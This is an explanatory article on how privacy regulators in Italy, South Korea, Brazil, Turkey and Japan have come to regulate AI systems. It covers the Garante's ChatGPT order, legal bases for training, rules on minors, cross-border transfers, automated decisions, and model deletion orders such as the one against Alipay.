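# Data protection authorities as de facto AI regulators outside the EU

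## What is a data protection authority, and why did it reach AI before other regulators?

A data protection authority, or privacy regulator, is a public body that enforces a country's law on personal data. Brazil has the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) and Turkey the Personal Data Protection Authority (KVKK). South Korea and Japan each have a Personal Information Protection Commission, usually abbreviated PIPC for South Korea's and PPC for Japan's. For most of their history these bodies dealt with marketing calls, credit files, patient records and security cameras. Since 2023 they have also dealt with AI. In many countries the privacy regulator was the first public body to demand answers from a chatbot's maker or force the chatbot offline, and it did so under a law that contains little or nothing about AI.

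### What the authority supervises

Most of data protection law depends on three concepts, which a gym can illustrate. Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable living person. The gym's membership list qualifies, and so does a door-entry log that records only membership numbers, because the gym can look up who has which number. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and so has the legal duties. The gym is the controller even if a software company stores the list for it. A legal basis is the ground that the law requires for using the data. The gym may take a member's bank details because it needs them to perform the membership contract, but it would need another legal basis, such as consent, to sell the membership list to a maker of protein bars.

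The list of accepted grounds varies by country. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts six in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and ten in Brazil's equivalent. India's 2023 act accepts consent or certain "legitimate uses". It has no counterpart to the "legitimate interests" ground found elsewhere, which lets a controller act without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. A developer training a language model on web pages cannot ask permission of everyone mentioned on them, so whether the training is lawful depends largely on whether the law offers a ground other than consent, and on who decides whether that ground applies.

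### What it can do

The authority makes the decision first, and the courts make it after that. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) explains that states are required to have an independent data protection authority by both the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty (the Council's members include Turkey and the United Kingdom). The authority needs independence because it also supervises governments, which are among the largest users of personal data.

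A data protection authority's powers range from giving advice to imposing fines. It can publish guidance or review a product before launch, as Sweden's authority does in a "sandbox" for companies. When it investigates under the GDPR, it may enter a controller's premises, audit it, and demand information and access to its systems. It can also order a controller to change or stop a practice, or to delete data, and it can fine the controller. Ahmed Baladi, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives two examples of fines in Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026). The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, a US company that collected photographs of faces from the web for a facial recognition service, €30.5 million. Hamburg's authority fined a financial firm nearly €500,000 for letting an algorithm alone reject credit card applications.

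Privacy regulators rarely impose fines and achieve most of their results through orders, negotiation and the threat of harsher action. According to official figures cited by PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 files in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000.

The mandate is also open-ended. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) includes in its summary of an authority's tasks any other task related to the protection of personal data. An authority with such a clause can treat a new technology that uses personal data as part of its existing work.

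### Why these bodies came first

The first reason is that data protection law covers any use of personal data by any technology, so no legislature had to extend it to AI. Iagê Zendron Miola, a director of Brazil's authority, told a conference that the Brazilian law does not explicitly mention AI, though it does cover automated decisions, according to the IAPP (2025), the professional association for privacy specialists. A regulator of medicines or broadcasting would first have had to show that a chatbot belonged to its sector.

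Large models are also trained on text about people. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, told Italy's authority in 2023 that its training data came from the public internet, licensed collections, and its users and hired trainers. It said it left out websites with large volumes of personal data and used a filtering tool to remove personal details at a later stage of training. These steps reduce the number of personal details but are unlikely to remove them all, since much of what people write is about other people. Data protection law also covers a model's output when it concerns a real person. In Poland, a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography.

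Anyone can complain to a privacy regulator, and the regulator can also act on its own initiative. In *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* (Andrews 2025), Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says that authorities lack the time and resources to examine every new product and will have to rely in part on consumer groups and the press. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023, but the complaints came only after its chatbot app topped the download charts in January 2025. The consumer group Euroconsumers complained first in Italy because it expected the Italian authority to act. Authorities therefore act quickly once a product is famous, but are much less likely to notice a model that has no public users.

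Laws written specifically for AI, meanwhile, were slow to arrive. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the EU's AI Act did not enter into force until 1 August 2024, and its duties phase in until 2028. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that 13 member states had not announced which bodies would enforce the Act a week before the deadline for naming them. For this reason, Baladi calls the GDPR the EU's first effective enforcement framework for AI across all sectors.

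### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, for example, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry that soon went well beyond it. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for training on those data, and generated inaccurate information about people. It also objected that nothing stopped children under 13 from using ChatGPT, which might give them answers unsuited to their age.

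On 30 March, ten days after the bug, the authority's president issued an urgent order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice. Nobody can run a chatbot for Italian users without processing their data, so the order was in effect a ban on the product. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

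On 11 April the Garante said it would suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained on their data, and give them a way to object. It had to let people correct false statements about themselves or, where correction was technically impossible, have the data erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interests. It also had to ask users their age, then submit a plan for verifying it, and pay for an information campaign in the Italian media.

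OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. It had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis. It could say only that it was still researching how to correct false statements, though people could send in requests. ChatGPT was back in Italy the same day, Fortune (2023) reported. The two conditions on age were meant largely to shield children from unsuitable answers, so the Garante had used a privacy law to regulate what a chatbot could say and to whom.

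After the Italian order, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries, and the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's national authorities, set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with OpenAI's new privacy notice, its opt-out from training and its age checks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That last claim is hard to prove, but the timing supports it, because OpenAI made the changes within weeks of the order after running the service for four months without them.

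In its final decision, in November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with an establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that it could do so only if a final decision already existed when the Irish base was recognised, and none did.

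Lawyers disagree about what remains of the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presumes that the Irish authority will take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an academic commentary, doubts that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had any Irish establishment. On that view, there may now be no European regulator with power to act on the launch of ChatGPT. The doubt is serious because the court assumed that a pending case moves to Ireland whole, without explaining where Ireland's power over earlier conduct would come from. When the court ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on the launch.

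For regulators elsewhere, though, the emergency order of March 2023 was more instructive than the fine. The court annulled only the decision of November 2024. The emergency order was not part of the case, and the judge noted that the GDPR lets a national authority adopt provisional measures in urgent cases even when another country's authority leads. The Garante has also continued to act against AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, partly over its safeguards for minors, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

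### What differs outside the EU

Privacy regulators in many countries outside the EU can use the Italian method because their laws share the GDPR's main parts: a required legal basis, duties to inform people, and an authority that can give orders. But they have no one-stop-shop that can move a Brazilian or Korean case to Dublin, and no common board that steers them towards one answer. Most importantly, they had no equivalent of the AI Act when they opened their first AI cases. An EU privacy regulator can leave the general safety of a high-risk system to the bodies that enforce the AI Act, and in some member states it is one of those bodies. Outside the EU, whatever the privacy regulator left alone at that time was likely to stay unregulated. Some of these countries, including South Korea, have since passed AI laws.

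Most AI developers are also foreign companies to a regulator outside the EU, a problem that EU regulators share. Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante's board, told the same conference as Miola that Italy had never collected its own €20 million fine from Clearview, because no international agreement obliges anyone in the United States to enforce it. DeepSeek told the Garante that EU law did not apply to it. Andrews suggests that South Korea's commission had more influence over DeepSeek because the company had appointed a representative in the country and wanted to cooperate. A national authority's influence over a foreign developer seems to depend more on how much the developer wants to stay in the market than on the size of the authority's fines.

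### De facto regulators and AI safety

A de facto AI regulator is a body that in practice sets and enforces rules for AI systems although no AI law gives it that task. It sets expectations that developers follow, it can stop a product, and it acts before any other body does. Italy's Garante met all three criteria in spring 2023. OpenAI rewrote its notices and sign-up process to meet the Garante's conditions, the Garante's order took ChatGPT offline in Italy, and no other regulator had acted sooner. An authority fails one of these criteria if developers ignore its guidance, if it never uses its powers against an AI product, or if a court or telecoms regulator blocks the product first. An authority can also lose the status. The Rome judgment leaves the Garante with little power over OpenAI's cross-border processing beyond emergency measures.

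A privacy regulator's work overlaps with AI safety governance but is not the same. AI safety governance means rules and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from what AI systems can do or how they behave, whether or not personal data are involved. For example, a model that helps someone make a weapon may harm thousands of people without using any of their personal data, while a chatbot that displays a stranger's conversation titles breaches privacy but endangers hardly anyone. Most of the cases so far involve both privacy and safety, a broad category that includes the companion app that talks to a lonely thirteen-year-old.

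Critics doubt that privacy regulators are suited to judging issues beyond privacy. *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, an essay on the European Data Protection Board's guidance about AI models, describes "privacy myopia" among authorities that have immense powers but no firmly enforced duty to weigh the consequences of using them. The essay is concerned with economic damage, but the same narrow focus could also lead an authority to police privacy notices closely and overlook a dangerous capability because no personal data are at stake. Whether that happens depends on how the authorities in South Korea, Brazil, Turkey, Japan and elsewhere have used their powers. Their decisions may add up to coherent governance of AI safety, or to a patchwork of personal data rules that only occasionally catches a dangerous product.

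## Which parts of privacy law give a regulator control over an AI system?

A privacy regulator's power over AI systems is limited to particular things that companies do with personal data. AI companies do many of these things, from collecting training text to scoring loan applicants. Each activity comes with its own legal duty, and a company that breaches that duty may have to change its product.

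Pelican, a hypothetical start-up in Toronto, offers a chatbot in South Korea, Brazil, Turkey and Japan. It scrapes public posts, trains a model on them, launches an app that becomes popular with teenagers, and sends users' prompts to rented servers in the United States. Later it sells banks a feature that screens loan applications. It must follow South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Turkey's Law No. 6698 and Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI).

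### Scraping public posts

One of the posts comes from a neighbourhood forum in São Paulo. A woman writes that her landlord, whom she names, kept her deposit while she was caring for her diabetic mother. The post contains personal data about the woman, her landlord and her mother, but only the woman chose to publish it.

Pelican needs a legal basis for collecting the post even though anyone can read it. Under Brazil's LGPD (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei Nº 13.709, de 14 de Agosto de 2018*, 2018, updated text), a company needs no consent for data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it must still respect their rights and consider the purpose and public interest that justified making the data available. The woman posted to warn her neighbours, which has little to do with training a chatbot. The law does allow new uses of public data if the new purpose is legitimate and specific.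 In Turkey, the data protection authority's November 2025 guide to generative AI says that a company scraping public data still needs a legal basis, though the fact that the data were public can help it justify the scraping, according to the Turkish chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

A regulator can make Pelican disclose how it handles personal data. Brazil's ANPD can demand an impact report, in which the company describes the data it collects, the risks to people and its safeguards. Under South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* (KLRI English translation, 2023), the PIPC can request documents once it suspects a violation or receives a complaint, and can send officials to the company's offices if the documents do not arrive. A Korean landlord in the same position could also ask Pelican where it found his data and why it uses them, and Pelican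 would have to tell him immediately. It can do so only if it has kept a searchable record of what it scraped, so its engineers have to build the dataset with this duty in mind.

### The legitimate-interests test

Pelican cannot ask millions of forum users for consent, so it must show that its legitimate interests outweigh the users' interests. Regulators usually assess this in three steps: purpose, necessity and balance.

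Pelican must first name a lawful and specific purpose. "Teaching a chatbot to answer questions in Portuguese" would probably qualify, but "developing future products" probably would not, because it is too vague for anyone to judge whether a particular post is necessary for it. The LGPD requires the controller to base its interest on a concrete situation.

The necessity step tests whether Pelican could achieve the same purpose with less personal data. A model can learn Portuguese without the landlord's name. Pelican could remove names before training, skip forums about illness, license some of its text, or use synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), which the Turkish guide recommends. Pelican will reply, fairly, that models improve with more text and that no filter catches everything. Those points justify collecting a lot of text, but they don't justify leaving the names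 in it.

The last step is to weigh Pelican's interest against the effects on the three people. The woman expected her neighbours to read the post, but not that a chatbot might repeat it years later. The chatbot could present an accusation against the landlord as fact. The mother never chose to publish anything. In Pelican's favour, a model is unlikely to memorise a post that appears only once, and many people will find the chatbot useful. Pelican can improve its case by stripping out names, blocking answers about private individuals and letting people object. Once its legal basis depends on those safeguards, Pelican can no longer drop them freely, so the test gives the regulator influence over the model's design as well as the paperwork.

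Countries weigh the company's interest against the person's rights differently. Under South Korea's PIPA, the company's interest must be "manifestly superior" to the person's rights, and the company must prove that it may act without consent. Brazil's LGPD allows the use unless the person's fundamental rights and freedoms prevail. If a regulator found the two sides exactly equal, Pelican's use would be allowed in Brazil but not in South Korea. Few real cases are that close, but the Korean wording makes it easier for the regulator to refuse.

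The mother's diabetes is a harder problem because Brazilian law treats health as sensitive data and does not accept legitimate interests as a basis for using it. The other grounds, such as specific consent or medical care, do not suit a company scraping the web. Read strictly, the law makes Pelican's use of that detail unlawful, however well the company balances interests. No developer can remove every mention of illness from billions of pages, so the regulator has to decide how many missed mentions it will tolerate, and that decision gives it much of its power over AI training.

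### When the law leans on consent

India's 2023 act, which has no legitimate-interests ground, leads to a different result. It exempts data that people have made public themselves, so Pelican could use what an Indian forum user wrote about herself. But to use what she wrote about her landlord and her mother, Pelican would need their consent, which it has no practical way to get. A regulator applying a legitimate-interests test can allow training on condition that the company filters names. India's regulator has less to negotiate with, because such a condition cannot replace consent.

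South Korea and Turkey have a legitimate-interests ground but still give consent a central place. The Turkish constitution allows the use of personal data only where the law permits it or the person explicitly consents (Turkish chapter, Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*). Under Turkey's guide to generative AI, valid consent would require Pelican to tell people what kind of AI system it runs, whether it will use their data to develop the system or only to operate it, and whether other people might see their data in the output.

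Japan differs from both models because a company there needs no listed legal basis to collect ordinary personal data. It must specify a purpose, announce it and keep to it. It needs consent to go beyond that purpose, collect sensitive data or pass personal data to somebody else. Japan's reform of its consent rules is meant partly to ease these requirements for AI developers. Pelican could therefore scrape a Japanese version of the forum post fairly easily, except for the mother's illness, which is sensitive data.

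### Training on users' conversations

After the launch, users' conversations give Pelican a new source of text. When one user asked for help with a letter to his bank, Pelican collected his account details and his worries about money to write it. Pelican now wants to train its next model on that information.

The relevant duty is purpose limitation, which allows a company to use data only for the purpose for which it collected the data. Under PIPA, Pelican would usually need separate consent for the new use, and it may not refuse service to people who decline an optional use. The Turkish guide recommends one consent for training on what users upload and another for training on what the chatbot produces. France's authority treats a system's learning phase and its everyday operation as separate purposes, according to Fazlioglu's survey of regulators' guidance, *How privacy and data protection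 laws apply to AI*. Pelican would have to add a consent setting for training and keep the conversations of people who refuse out of its training data.

South Korea has decided that this rule is too strict for some AI projects. On 20 August 2026 its parliament passed an amendment that lets companies reuse lawfully collected personal data for AI development (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026). It applies where anonymised or pseudonymised data (data stripped of direct identifiers) would not be enough, or where the development serves the public interest. It replaces a general prohibition with a permit system run by the privacy regulator. The PIPC must review each use, though it plans a faster procedure for technologies similar to those it has already reviewed. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so not before late February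 2027. Because it covers only lawfully collected data, it would help a bank with years of recorded customer calls more than Pelican, which has posts of doubtful origin.

If Pelican trains on the conversations anyway, the regulator can order it to stop. It is less clear whether the regulator can also make Pelican destroy the finished model, since the model is not simply a copy of the conversations.

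### An app that teenagers use

Pelican's app must tell users what it collects, why, and who receives it. Brazil's LGPD requires companies to handle all minors' data in their best interest, and to obtain a parent's consent for children, whom Brazilian law defines as under 12. Companies must make reasonable efforts to check that the consent came from a parent. South Korea's PIPA requires a parent or other legal representative to consent for anyone under 14. Pelican can therefore accept a 15-year-old's own consent in Seoul as it would an adult's, but in São Paulo it must still handle a 15-year-old's data in that user's best interest.

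The regulator can ask how Pelican checks ages and how many children use the app. Pelican may have to add an age check, a parental consent form and a privacy notice that a child can follow. The Brazilian rule could also allow the ANPD to challenge how the product behaves when that behaviour depends on a child's data. For example, if Pelican uses a 14-year-old's past conversations to work out what will keep her chatting at two in the morning, the ANPD could argue that this use of her data is not in her best interest. The argument would be much weaker against a chatbot that gave her dangerous dieting advice without using anything it knew about her.

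Pelican must also keep the conversations secure. After a serious leak, the ANPD can order a company to publicise it widely and limit the damage. South Korea's rules became stricter in 2026, as the law firm Lee & Ko explains in Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026). In situations defined by decree, a company must now warn people as soon as it learns that a leak may have happened. A bug like the one that exposed ChatGPT conversation titles in 2023 could trigger that duty within hours, so Pelican would need engineers who can quickly work out which users it may have affected.

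### Prompts on a foreign server

Pelican makes a cross-border transfer each time it sends a Brazilian user's prompt to its American servers. The LGPD allows this if the destination protects data adequately, if the company offers safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or in a few other cases, including specific consent. Turkey has a similar system, with rules that changed on 1 June 2024, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Data Protection Law 2024*. Japan generally requires consent unless the recipient's country or the recipient itself meets Japanese standards. In July 2026, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that South Korea's PIPC planned to introduce standard contracts, along with impact assessments for large or sensitive transfers.

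Transfer rules give a regulator a lot of power over a foreign chatbot because it may have no local servers. South Korea's PIPC can order a company to suspend transfers and fine it if it refuses. Pelican would then have to sign new contracts, rent servers in the country or withdraw. But none of this makes the chatbot safer, since the model would give the same answers from a server in Seoul.

### Screening loan applicants

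Pelican's last product reads a loan application and recommends whether to accept it. A bank in Seoul automatically follows its recommendation to reject a self-employed baker. PIPA gives her rights against fully automated decisions about her. She can ask for an explanation, which must include the result, the types of data the bank used and how they affected the decision, according to Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era*. The bank must also publish its criteria.

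In some cases a person can reject an automated decision altogether, and the company must then set it aside or have a human reconsider it. The baker may not have this right, because it does not apply where the company relied on consent, a legal requirement or a contract, and a bank can often claim one of those. The bank could also avoid the automated-decision rules by having an employee approve each recommendation, though a regulator may ask whether that employee ever disagrees with the software.

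Brazil gives applicants a right to have an automated decision reviewed. The president vetoed a clause requiring a human reviewer, so a second algorithm could in principle do the review. But if a company refuses to explain its criteria because they are a trade secret, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to letting a regulator inspect how an AI system behaves. Turkey's right is narrower, since people can object only to a result that harms them and comes entirely from automated analysis. Japan's APPI has no specific right of this kind.

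The bank decides to use the tool on its customers, so it is the controller for those decisions. Pelican remains the controller for the training. Pelican would have to record which factors influence each score, because otherwise the bank could not answer the baker or the regulator.

### The four laws compared

| | South Korea | Brazil | Turkey | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bases usable for training | Consent; legitimate interests if "manifestly superior" | Consent; legitimate interests unless the person's rights prevail | Explicit consent; legitimate interests | None needed for ordinary data within a stated purpose; consent for most sensitive data |
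| Public data | Need a legal basis | No consent needed if the person clearly made them public, but other duties remain | Need a legal basis; being public counts in the balance | Still protected; sensitive details need consent unless the person or certain bodies published them |
| Automated decisions | Explanation; refusal in some cases | Review and information about criteria | Objection to a harmful result | No specific right |
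| Foreign companies | Depends on services offered to people in Korea, effects there, or a Korean establishment | Covered if they serve people in Brazil or collect data there | No express rule, but KVKK applies the law to them | Covered if they serve people in Japan |
| Power to suspend | Order against a company that has violated the law | Preventive measure; suspension as a later sanction | Order if use is clearly unlawful and serious harm is likely | Order after an ignored recommendation; emergency order in serious cases |
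| Maximum fine | 3% of revenue; 10% for grave or repeated violations | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation | TRY 17,092,242 in 2026 | ¥100 million for a company that disobeys an order |

South Korea's 10% limit is new. Parliament passed it on 12 February 2026 and the government promulgated it on 10 March, as Min (2026), in *South Korea overhauls PIPA and ties fines to CEO accountability*, records. It took effect on Friday 11 September, the date that the PIPC confirmed the day before, according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026). It applies in three situations:

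- a company commits another violation within three years of a previous penalty, intentionally or through gross negligence;
- a violation affects at least 10 million people and the company acted intentionally or with gross negligence;
- a data breach happens because the company did not obey a corrective order.

Other violations still have a 3% limit. Both limits are calculated without revenue unrelated to the violation. A company that has no revenue, or whose revenue the PIPC cannot easily calculate, faces a fixed limit instead, which the amendment sets at 5 billion won for the most serious cases.

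A smaller change may matter more to a fast-growing AI company. Since 19 May 2026, the PIPC has based penalties on the previous year's revenue or the three-year average, whichever is higher, instead of always using the average, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). If Pelican earned 10 billion, 40 billion and then 100 billion won in South Korea in successive years, its average would be 50 billion won, and the change would double its maximum penalty under the 3% rule from 1.5 billion to 3 billion won.

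These percentages apply mainly to the misuse, unlawful transfer or loss of data. Breaches of PIPA's rules on automated decisions are not on its list of violations that lead to revenue-based penalties. A bank therefore risks a far larger penalty for unlawfully sharing the baker's file than for refusing to explain why it rejected her.

For a product already in use, the power to suspend matters more than any fine, and how soon the regulator can use that power matters most. PIPA allows the PIPC to suspend data processing by a company that has violated the law. According to ZDNet Korea, a bill that would let the PIPC act before confirming a violation was still before a parliamentary committee in July 2026. In Brazil, the ANPD can impose a formal suspension for up to six months, renewable once, but only after trying a milder sanction in the same case. It can also issue a preventive measure, a provisional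 order that stops a practice before the investigation is finished. It used one to halt Meta's AI training in 2024.

### How guidance comes to bind

Much of this law uses phrases that a company cannot apply with confidence, such as "manifestly superior" and "best interest", so regulators publish guidance on how they interpret them. The guidance usually has no legal force, but the regulator that wrote it will also run any later investigation, so a company knows in advance which arguments are likely to fail. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that also handles privacy cases, warned AI companies against "quietly changing" their privacy policies to allow more use of data. Fazlioglu observes that such guidance foreshadowed the agency's enforcement priorities.

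Suppose Pelican's Turkish app has one consent box for training on both uploads and outputs, although the Turkish guide recommends two. If a user complains, Pelican will have to persuade the KVKK that the authority's published reading is wrong, possibly while the authority considers halting Pelican's processing. Adding a second box is much easier. Turkey has no AI law, and the Turkish chapter of Chambers' AI guide reports that companies and institutions there increasingly rely on non-binding documents as a result.

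Sometimes the statute strengthens the guidance. The LGPD gives the ANPD the final word within the administration on what the law means, although companies can still go to court. In South Korea, the *Supplementary rules for the interpretation and application* of PIPA, which deal partly with data from the EU, state that violating them may count as violating the act. The PIPC can also inspect a company without suspecting it of anything and recommend corrections. The company has ten days to say whether it accepts. If it accepts, the recommendation becomes a corrective order, and a data breach that results from disobeying such an order can now lead to the 10% penalty. A company that refuses risks a full inspection.

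Guidance can also affect the size of a fine. The PIPC may waive a penalty if a company had good reason to think its conduct was legal. A company has a strong case for this if it followed the commission's published advice, but a weak one if it read the advice and ignored it, which may also make gross negligence harder to deny.

Companies benefit from this too, because a regulator will find it awkward to punish conduct that it has publicly approved. The PIPC already offers advance reviews and no-action letters, which state that it does not intend to act against a planned product. However, guidance can receive less public scrutiny than regulation. The ANPD must hold a public consultation and assess the likely impact before it issues a regulation, but the LGPD does not expressly require either for guidance. A regulator can therefore change how companies build AI by publishing a document that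 no legislature has debated and no court has examined, and few companies will want to be the first to test it in court.

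## Can a privacy regulator order an AI model to be deleted?

On 22 January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would have enough money to pay. Alipay had trained the model on data about users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, who had not consented. Ordering a company to destroy a model because it was built on unlawfully used data is called model deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission had used this remedy earlier, for example in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. Kyoungsic Min wrote for the IAPP that European authorities had so far concentrated on the underlying data.

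### Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay

Apple's customers in South Korea can pay for App Store purchases through Kakao Pay. Apple sometimes combines several small purchases into one bill, and the customer may not have enough money when it is charged. Apple therefore used a "non-sufficient funds" score, which Yun (2025), in *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data*, describes as a rating from 0 to 100 of how likely a customer is to be short of money. Alipay already passed payment information from Kakao Pay to Apple, and Apple had it calculate the scores too.

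Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about 16 million users to build the model, in three batches between April and July 2018, according to the PIPC (2025). The information included 24 items, among them phone numbers, email addresses, sign-up dates, account balances, and the number of payments and top-ups in the past seven days. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay then sent data every day so that Alipay could score each user and keep updating the model. The transfers covered about 40 million people and came to 54.2 billion records, or roughly 30 million a day. Fewer than a fifth of users had linked Kakao Pay to Apple, but the company sent everyone's data, including Android users' data.

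Kakao Pay has stressed that it hashed the data. Hashing turns a phone number into a random-looking string, but the same number always produces the same string. There are only about 100 million possible Korean mobile numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for matches, unless the sender has mixed in a secret value. Even then, the recipient can follow one person's balance from day to day.

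The legal dispute was over whether Alipay was working for Kakao Pay or for Apple. Under PIPA, a company can outsource data processing without consent if it tells people it is doing so, but it needs a legal basis such as consent to give data to a third party for that party's own purposes. Kakao Pay said it had outsourced the scoring to Alipay. The PIPC decided that Alipay was working for Apple, so Kakao Pay had in effect given its users' data to Apple without the users' consent.

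The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.968 billion won (about $4.2 million). It fined Apple 2.405 billion won, plus 2.2 million won, for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data abroad. Alipay paid no fine but had to destroy the model. The PIPC explained that Alipay had built the model on unlawfully provided and transferred data, and that destroying it would address the root cause of the violations.

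The PIPC objected to where the model came from and did not argue that anyone could recover a phone number from it. PIPA does not mention model deletion, but the commission can order the suspension of processing and other measures needed to protect personal data. That power is broad enough to cover deleting a model, though a company could argue that deleting one that contains no personal data protects nobody.

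### The court's ruling on Kakao Pay

Kakao Pay sued, and on 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all its claims. Users had agreed to let Kakao Pay use their data for identification, authentication and billing. The judges held that this was not specific and clear consent to the transfer or the scoring, according to Sung's *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (2026). They also noted that Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data about people who did not use Apple's services.

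The court agreed with the PIPC that Alipay was Apple's contractor. Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to bill purchases singly or together, as Asia Economy's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* explains. 박 (2026) reported in *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍*, in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, that the judges also treated the 24 items and the resulting score as substantively the same information. That makes it hard for Kakao Pay to argue that Apple received only a number.

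This part of the judgment could affect many AI suppliers. Banks often send customer data to an outside firm that runs its own fraud or credit model and returns only a result. They have generally treated this as outsourcing, but a court could now treat it as giving data to a third party, which requires consent. Lawyers will have to look at who benefits from the model as well as what the contract calls the arrangement.

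The court did not rule on the deletion order, which the PIPC had addressed to Alipay. Kakao Pay's lawsuit concerned its own fine and the orders to correct its practices and publicise the sanctions. The judgment supports the PIPC's premise that the data had reached Alipay unlawfully, but no judge has yet decided in this case whether an unlawful transfer justifies destroying the resulting model.

Kakao Pay appealed later in June (Lee, 2026, *KakaoPay takes Alipay data-transfer case to appellate court in South Korea*). If the higher court accepts that this was ordinary outsourcing, the deletion order will lose its stated justification, although it would probably stay in force until Alipay challenged it or the PIPC withdrew it. Kakao Pay also faces a penalty of about 13 billion won from South Korea's financial regulator and a police investigation over the same transfers (Kang, 2026, *Court Ruling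 Not Yet Finalized*). Bizhankook reported that financial supervisors reviewed nine contracts between Kakao Pay and Alipay and found no clause that outsourced the scoring, which weakens Kakao Pay's main argument.

It is also unclear whether Alipay has obeyed. In December 2025 the PIPC said that companies had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 orders and recommendations due in the first half of that year. Asia Economy's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) names many of the companies, but not Alipay. Deleting a model is harder to verify than changing a privacy policy, which a regulator can check by reading it. Without access to a foreign company's servers and backups, the regulator has to trust a written assurance that every copy of the model has been destroyed.

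### Scatter Lab and the chatbot Iruda

Four years earlier, the PIPC had dealt with a model trained on much more intimate data. In December 2020 the Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks. Users complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

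The personal details came from real conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. People had submitted these chats to two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and the dating-advice app Science of Love. Scatter Lab trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses, according to FPF's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Iruda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties, so a user might receive a sentence that a real woman had written to her boyfriend.

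On 28 April 2021 the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had committed eight violations and imposed penalties totalling 103.3 million won, or about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the PIPC held that nobody could have expected this to mean a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent. The PIPC also issued corrective orders, but neither FPF's account nor Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* mentions an order to delete the model.

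The PIPC had less need to order deletion because Scatter Lab had already promised, on 15 January 2021, to discard both the database and the model. The investigation had begun three days earlier. The company maintained that the model could not leak personal information because it had learned only conversation patterns and stored them as numbers, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. That may have been true of the model, but the reply database stored actual sentences, and deleting it would have stopped Iruda from repeating them. In Alipay's case, the PIPC went further and ordered the model destroyed.

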